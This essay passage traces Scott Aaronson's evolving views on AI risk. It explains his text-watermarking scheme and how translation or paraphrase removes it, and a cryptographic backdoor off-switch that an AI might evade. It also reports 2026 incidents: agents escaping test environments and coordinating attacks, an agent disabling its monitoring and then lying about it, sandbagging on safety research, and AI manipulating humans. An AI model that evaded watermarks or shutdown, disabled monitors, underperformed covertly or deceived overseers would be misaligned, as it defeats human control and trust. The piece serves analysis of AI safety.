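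Aaronson told Filan that he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that we were doomed if AI jumped straight from systems like GPT to systems that only pretended to be like GPT. Preventing this would have meant stopping technological progress without a reason that outsiders could check, and he doubted the world would go along with that. In the lecture, he had recommended the "methodological assumption" that we don't live in a world with such a jump, since nothing we did there would help. He also thought AI was more likely to develop gradually.

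This is sound advice on what to research, but it doesn't address how fast to build AI. Someone who puts the chance of a sudden jump at 30% loses little by studying GPT, but has a strong reason to oppose training its successors.

### The watermark

OpenAI had recruited Aaronson hoping for a theory. Its researchers pointed to a 1990 theorem, IP = PSPACE, which shows how a weak verifier can learn the truth from an all-powerful prover it doesn't trust by asking well-chosen questions. A superintelligent alien could use this method to convince us that white can always win at chess, if that is so, through a short exchange and a little arithmetic on our part. Aaronson never managed to turn this into more than an analogy for AI, because the proof needs an exact definition of a win for white, and nobody has an exact definition of an AI that loves humanity. He decided to start with a problem "more annoying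 than existential".

Aaronson chose to work on how to tell whether GPT had written a text. Most of the misuses he could think of, such as plagiarism, propaganda and impersonation, depend on hiding GPT's involvement. OpenAI could log everything GPT wrote, but using the log to check whether a text came from GPT might reveal what other people had used it for. OpenAI could also train a second AI to spot GPT's style, but such detectors had already flagged the Declaration of Independence and parts of the Bible as AI-written, and they should get worse as GPT gets better at writing like a person. He instead proposed a watermark, a statistical signal in the choice of words that can't be detected without a secret key.

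A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns every possible next token *i* a probability p_i, and the software normally draws one at random using these probabilities. Aaronson replaced the random draw with a calculation based on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. For each possible token *i*, the function takes the string of five tokens that would end in *i* and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i).

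An unlikely token needs a number very close to 1 to win. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the function returns 0.6 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The first token gets 0.6^(1/0.9), or about 0.567, and the second gets 0.9^10, or about 0.349, so the first wins. If the function had returned 0.96 for the second token, it would have gotten 0.96^10, or about 0.665, and won.

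To anyone without the key, each token still appears with exactly the probability the model assigned it. If r_i is uniformly random, then −ln(r_i)/p_i behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of p_i. The token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i) has the shortest wait, and because the rates add up to 1, event *i* comes first with probability p_i. The watermark therefore does not reduce the quality of the text, which Aaronson said surprised some of the people he explained it to.

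Someone with the key can check a text without the prompt or the model's probabilities. They recompute r for each string of five tokens and add up ln(1/(1−r)). In ordinary text these terms average 1. Watermarked text scores higher because the rule tends to choose tokens with large values of r. A token with r = 0.6 adds 0.92 to the score, and one with r = 0.96 adds 3.22. If every step had the two probabilities in the example, the average would be about 1.26.

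Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to tell whether a text is watermarked grows like (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where α is the acceptable chance of error and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. Halving the entropy quadruples the length of text needed, while going from one error in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles it. A list of the first 200 primes is almost impossible to watermark because each token is nearly predetermined. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough.

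The signal survives small edits, which leave most of the five-token strings intact. But a student can remove it by asking for the essay in French and running it through a translator, or by having another AI paraphrase it. In his Montenegro slides, Aaronson gave another attack, in which the user asks GPT to put "pineapple" between every two words and then presumably deletes the pineapples.

Those slides, from May 2023, still listed the watermark as a "non-deployed prototype". In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), he said every company was wary of going first because it might lose some customers to a competitor. OpenAI had also worried that a public detector would help people learn to evade it. In October 2024, Google published a watermarking method based on his proposal.

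The watermark is a good example of the research Aaronson wanted, with a concrete misuse, a theorem, a working test and known ways to fail. But we can learn little from it about aligning stronger systems. The scheme is a wrapper around the model that doesn't change its goals, so it would work equally well on an honest AI and a scheming one. It also relies on opponents putting in little effort, which Aaronson told Axios is true of most academic cheaters but which one can't assume of a superhuman AI with something to hide. He said that watermarking wouldn't "save the world from the Terminator". The companies' reluctance may be the more useful lesson, since competitive concerns stalled even a safeguard that took few resources and didn't harm the product.

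Another of his projects was closer to alignment. Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists had shown how to hide a backdoor in a small neural network so that finding it requires solving a problem widely believed to be intractable. Aaronson suggested using such a backdoor as an off switch, a secret input that shuts the AI down and that the AI can't find by searching its own parameters. He saw that the AI could get around this by building a successor without the backdoor, though it would then face the problem of aligning that successor, or by blocking any shutdown command before acting on it.

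### Barak and Edelman's version

Aaronson's case was about how to study the danger, whereas Barak and Edelman argued about the danger itself in their November 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. Aaronson had welcomed the essay as very similar to his own outlook, and Barak and Edelman placed themselves in his Reform camp. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but didn't think it would end up in charge.

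They argued that an AI pursuing its own goals over years would compete with people helped by AIs that have short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, rather than with unaided humans. Humans would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were far more powerful than any others in several key fields.

Barak and Edelman doubted this mainly because the world is unpredictable. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one a few days ahead, but the advantage fades as the forecast gets longer. They expected the same of strategy. They thought an AI engineer might far outdo a human one, but an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage. They cited Swedish army test scores, in which the heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2.

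They also expected developers to train powerful AIs on short tasks, because a learner gets very little signal from a reward that comes only after a long chain of actions. Such training, they argued, gives an AI no reason to develop an unrelated long-term goal. GPT-3, for example, could make its own text almost perfectly predictable by writing "blah" forever, with only a few bad guesses at the start. It doesn't, because its training rewarded each guess separately.

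The essay gives a partial reply to Vanessa Kosoy's story of a gradual handover, which the eight differences had left unanswered. It argues that people would keep long-range decisions for themselves, because AI would have little to add to them and company boards wouldn't blindly trust a strategy that nobody could explain. But the Swedish scores compare humans with other humans, and boards might hand over decisions to an AI that is merely cheaper and faster. Critics also described another way an AI could end up with a long-term goal. If it happened to pick one up during training, it would have a reason to do well on every short task so that further training wouldn't change the goal, and its record would look just like a harmless AI's.

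### Orthogonality

In his March post on why he wasn't terrified, Aaronson discussed the orthogonality thesis, which Melanie Mitchell had doubted in her column. He had only recently realized that he rejected it "in its practically-relevant version", and offered a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. He thought intelligence and goals can be largely independent, but usually only if someone works to make them so. He argued that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and credited it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He also called the Second World War a test of the thesis, arguing that the more moral side won partly because it attracted the better scientists.

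The history didn't persuade everyone. One commenter brought up Fritz Haber, the brilliant chemist who developed poison gas for Germany in the First World War, and another pointed out that Stalin's army had done most of the fighting against the Nazis. Yudkowsky objected in comment 20 that all the evidence came from humans, who share most of their emotions and much of their culture. He argued that a paperclip maximizer might well reflect on its goals, but it would do so from a different starting point and needn't end up friendly.

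Aaronson replied in comment 23 that he had never denied that a paperclip-maximizing superintelligence was possible. He thought the minds people were likely to build would be more like GPT, learning about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". This is a reasonable claim about what such an AI would know, but it doesn't show that the AI would care, since a psychopath can understand what other people consider right without caring about it.

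He admitted that his answer to the question in the title was largely emotional. Bullies had tormented him at school for being clever, and he now felt that people were asking him to fear another mind because it was clever. He put the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and thought it about as likely, or more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favored going ahead, with "extreme caution".

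### The pause

Later that month, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training larger models. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that a pause was far too little and that governments should shut such work down entirely, with military strikes on data centers if necessary. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asked the signatories whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press or the Internet, why the pause should last six months, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and whether they had been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier.

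He thought the Orthodox had a straight answer to each question. They would say that AI differs from the printing press because it could become to us what we are to orangutans, and that a six-month pause is much too short but better than nothing. They would also say that it will be safe to resume when we can explain mathematically why our AIs won't do anything bad, and that GPT-4 is terrifying because it is so impressive. He was baffled instead by the signatories who still mocked both GPT's abilities and the predictions of an AI apocalypse.

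Aaronson hadn't signed, but he wrote that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI might be enough to change his mind. This standard is awkward for someone who wanted to foresee dangers, because a pause does the most good before a tragedy. Two days later, in *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson (2023) confessed that he had no belief system for deciding whether AI should pause, and that he mostly had quips and jokes.

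### What would change his mind

Filan asked Aaronson what evidence would make him more or less worried. Aaronson said he would worry less if AIs became much more powerful and spread through daily life while remaining obviously tools, with no more intention of taking over than Microsoft Excel, though he noted that Yudkowsky would suspect them of biding their time. He would be more scared the first time an AI deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself over the Internet and covered its tracks. He expected that to change the whole debate, because everyone could see that the danger was no longer science fiction.

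Aaronson had also been looking for something he could measure. He wanted a test on which smarter AIs would score higher, people could recognize a superhuman score, and a high enough score would mean danger. The last condition rules out chess, where computers had been superhuman for a quarter of a century without alarming anyone. Open mathematical problems seemed to him a little closer, since nobody then knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis but mathematicians could recognize a proof. Tests of hacking or deception were other possibilities. He hadn't settled on a measure by May, when he asked in his slides what the vertical axis of such a graph should be.

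A good test still wouldn't help if the ability appeared all at once, as some abilities of language models already had. But if scores rose along a curve that people could extend, they might find that the next, larger model would score in a range they had agreed beforehand to call dangerous. Aaronson would then have an argument for abruptly halting AI development that he could explain to anyone in business, government or science, and he told Filan that he could clearly imagine it putting him in the "doomerist camp".

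## How his view moved in 2025 and 2026

### Reading Yudkowsky and Soares

Aaronson's one-year leave at OpenAI became two years, on a "Superalignment" team that no longer exists. In 2025 he read a draft of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in his post about the book he urged readers to move towards Yudkowsky's view, even if they couldn't accept all of it.

Aaronson now accepted several things he had once thought too remote to worry about. AI models had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and had hacked the criteria their makers used to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky had warned decades earlier. AI companies were racing each other and dropping promises about safety and transparency that got in the way. He thought a reader who agreed with only a quarter of the book would probably still finish it convinced, as he was, that governments need to be more cautious about AI and that citizens should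 press them to be.

He was still much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. He didn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that matters in practice. In the book's scenario, an AI copies itself across the Internet, builds robot factories and releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the earth's surface in hours or days. He wrote that "a large part of me still screams out" that there must be practical bottlenecks. He had made the same objection in 2022 to the scenario in which a lab makes nanobots on request. Three years of progress had changed his view of what AI can do with text and code much more than his view of what it can do in the physical world.

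When a reader, Nick Drozd, asked what caution would mean in practice, Aaronson pointed to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed. It would have made AI companies disclose their safety plans, guard their models against theft and pay for damage done by the most expensive ones, and it would have protected whistleblowers. Drozd replied that Aaronson had once called the bill "basically irrelevant" to fears of doom. Aaronson saw no contradiction, because he regarded the bill as a first step that governments would need to build on. Regulating in steps is sensible for most technologies, but it assumes there will be time for the later steps.

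Another reader, matt, argued that people who ignored far-off AI in 2015 had been right, since nobody had accomplished anything significant on alignment with the ten-year head start. Aaronson agreed in comment 19. He still endorsed asking Yudkowsky's followers, as he had in 2008, what exactly they wanted him to do about the danger from AI. He added that Yudkowsky may even have brought the danger closer. Elon Musk and Google's founders had noticed the warnings, and Aaronson thought this had played a direct role in the founding of DeepMind and then OpenAI. By 2025 he thought there were straightforward things to ask for, such as safety regulation and more alignment research.

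Having no useful experiment to run was a good reason for Aaronson to stay in quantum computing in 2008, but it didn't justify his belief that human-level AI was centuries away.

In the post, he also announced that he would debate the orthogonality thesis with Soares that weekend at LessOnline, a conference for rationalist bloggers in Berkeley. The day before the debate, he described the thesis in human terms, as the belief that having a PhD doesn't make you any less likely to become a Nazi. He was skeptical of its strong forms but called it "a huge question" with no obvious answer, a more tentative position than his rejection of it in 2023. Two readers asked in the comments for a video or an account of the debate but got no reply there. In February 2026, Aaronson announced that he would host Soares in Austin for a talk about the book.

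### The tests of 2006

In late February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to commandeer Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without a human in charge. The next month, in *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that Yudkowsky and others had warned him of something like this fifteen or twenty years earlier, and that he had told them they read too much science fiction, an argument he now wanted to retire forever. In August, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers, he wrote that people had ridiculed the rationalists for predicting exactly this. He took some comfort that the agents were "merely" trying to cheat on their tests and that nobody had died.

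His fullest statement came on 15 September, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026). It began with what he and other skeptics had said twenty years earlier. They found it wildly implausible that a self-improving AI would emerge from a hacker's basement and take over the world without warning. They expected to see signs first. The time to panic would be when AI agents escaped containment and conspired to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals, and when AIs solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems, which carry million-dollar prizes.

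Both signs had now appeared. Agents had escaped and hacked other companies, and the week before the post, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The solution covers a fluid with an outside force acting on it. Aaronson described his position as the skeptical one of 2006 "updated with intellectual honesty", then wrote it out as a long scream of capital A's.

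The test is fair because the skeptics set it before they knew the result. The events fit it imperfectly on one point, since the skeptics had imagined agents with strange goals and the real ones were pursuing better scores.

Aaronson concluded that the Singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. He still unloaded the dishwasher, for example, but he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. He also conceded that Yudkowsky had been right on the main question of what the greatest challenge facing civilization in our lifetimes would be, while "you and I were *wrong* about it".

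Aaronson also returned to the religious comparison, this time using Christianity. People sometimes ask him how he, as a Jew, can get along with evangelical Texans who believe that when Christ returns, Jews must accept him or roast in hell. He replies that accepting Christ only *after* he returns sounds like a great deal. In 2022 he had used religion to allow for a second branch of alignment, whose members could respect the prophet without obeying him. Now he granted that AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky comes across as a messianic prophet, but argued that this no longer mattered because people only had to believe "the front-page news".

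The joke overstates how much of Yudkowsky's view has been confirmed. Christ's return would settle most of Christian doctrine at once. Agents that hack servers and prove theorems show that AI is powerful and hard to control, but they don't confirm or refute Yudkowsky's further prediction that a superhuman AI built with anything like our current understanding would almost certainly kill everyone. Aaronson didn't say that this prediction had been confirmed. He wrote of "enormous uncertainty" about the rest of our lives, used neither "Orthodox" nor "Reform", and urged mathematicians to join the alignment researchers.

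Researchers still disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes from AI are. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. In November, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026).

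Aaronson's posts that autumn were mostly about mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, on 7 October, Aaronson (2026) described OpenAI's release of 372 results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. A month later an AI proved a conjecture that bears his name, as he announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.

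On 20 November, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recounted a conversation with Moshkovitz about a water leak at home. He told her that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, in 12 to 18 months. She said, "We should still fix the leak." Four days later, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) prayed that this "terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world that he and his children would be glad to live in.

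### His 2023 conditions

Aaronson had told Filan that he would be more scared if an AI deceived people for its own ends and covered its tracks. This has partly happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the agents' test.

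In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that took a routine instruction as permission to weaken its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, though the behavior might be harmless over-persistence. Agents have now conspired, broken out and lied, but in separate incidents. Neither account establishes that an agent had a purpose unrelated to its task.

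Aaronson had expected such an event to change the whole debate. In September he complained instead about a "neverending shell game", in which people say that AI will never do something and then, once it has, say that no one ever denied it could. He had also said in 2023 that one major tragedy might persuade him to support a pause, but he had since moved towards stricter regulation without such a tragedy.

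His other condition was a test with a danger level agreed on in advance, and he had considered using unsolved problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since cut it to 76,000, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. But people had not agreed beforehand that an AI able to do this would be too dangerous to develop further, so the proof gave nobody a reason to stop.

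Anthropic came closest to fixing a level in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, defines "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That autumn, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI #193*. Aaronson wanted a shared standard, however, and this is one company's rule for itself.

In 2022, OpenAI hoped Aaronson would find a way for a weak checker to trust a much stronger prover. The Riemann proof also comes close to this, though only in mathematics. Aaronson warned that even there, a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit bugs in Lean to "prove" something false, but he saw no sign that this was happening.

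### The eight differences in late 2026

Events have tested some of the differences far more than others.

1. AI and everything else. Aaronson has moved a long way towards the Orthodox position. He wrote in September that there was no longer any real uncertainty that the future would mostly revolve around AI. He still thought in 2025 that the dangers interact, since people demoralized by other crises may not bother to deflect the asteroid. In June 2026, the White House used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its new model, Fable, and even the company's own foreign employees could no longer use it. Aaronson saw this as President Trump's revenge on a company with principles. It supports the Reform view that the health of American democracy affects AI, although an Orthodox reader could reply that it mattered because of what it did to the engineers.

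2. Public outreach. This difference has nearly disappeared, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI now work hard to persuade the public. A year after their book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, could point to a bestseller that people from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon had praised and a congressman had held up in Congress. They gave away a thousand electronic copies, explaining that "we need all hands on deck". Aaronson had recommended the book to everyone on earth who cares about the future. Sales and endorsements don't show whether it has changed any government's policy.

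3. Misaligned AI or misuse. Aaronson expected misuse to endanger human survival much earlier than misaligned AI would. In 2026, both kinds of danger grew within months of each other. Anthropic found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state, which would make it a formidable weapon in the wrong hands, and by summer agents were breaking into companies without anyone telling them to. In November, Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, took seriously the rumors that AI companies could break encryption now in use, though he had no specific information. The short interval fits Kokotajlo's guess of about a year better than Aaronson's guess of decades. But neither danger has yet threatened human survival, so nobody knows which will do so first.

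4. Research on existing systems. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) gives each camp something. On matched coding tasks, its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the researchers described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as work on making AI more capable. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. The researchers learned this by experimenting on a real system, as the Reform camp recommends, and they caught the behavior while it was still partial. But their monitors mostly missed it, and they couldn't find the exact cause. If models quietly do worse work on safety, researchers who rely on them for help may get less of it than they think.

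5. Fast or slow takeoff. The warning signs did come first, as Aaronson and the skeptics of 2006 had said they would. They came over a few years, however, whereas his slow-moving trainwreck was supposed to be visible decades ahead. METR measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it put this at up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. This is the kind of curve Aaronson had wanted to extend into the future, but it has no agreed danger level marked on it. A takeoff in hours or days hasn't happened. One that lasts more than a decade, which Aaronson firmly expected in 2022, now looks much less likely.

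6. The pivotal act. There is hardly any new evidence here, because nobody is known to have attempted one. Aaronson's worry that the act would cause the calamity is as untested as the Orthodox worry about what will happen without it. In 2025 he was defending disclosure and liability rules, which he described as proposals "short of airstrikes", and these are far less drastic than anything the term was meant to cover.

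7. Mainstream science. Some mainstream scientists have come over of their own accord. Aaronson wrote of dozens of mathematical researchers who had decided to confront AI directly, among them his friend Mike Winer, a physicist who now works at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. But the Orthodox complaint that science is too slow has grown stronger. Aaronson compared journal editors awaiting the flood of AI-assisted papers to soldiers fortifying a city against 50,000 orcs, and said that AI would have to do part of the reviewing. When OpenAI released its 372 results, it appeared that no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs. New blocks now reach his blockchain faster than people can check them. He nonetheless wanted to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics, partly because of his worries about misalignment.

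8. The limits of pure intelligence. Agents have shown that they can get out of a test environment and into other people's computers. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien wrote that the OpenAI agents chose leaders and coordinated to acquire resources and Internet access, and that in a similar incident at Anthropic the AI manipulated humans. Those are early steps in the Orthodox story, and they make it harder to believe that an AI would struggle to find human allies. The later steps, in which an AI secures its own power supply and builds things in the physical world without people's consent, remain untested. In August, Aaronson noted that the agents hadn't shut down or destroyed any real-world infrastructure. The bottlenecks he expects may be real, but it's also possible that no AI has yet tried to get past them.
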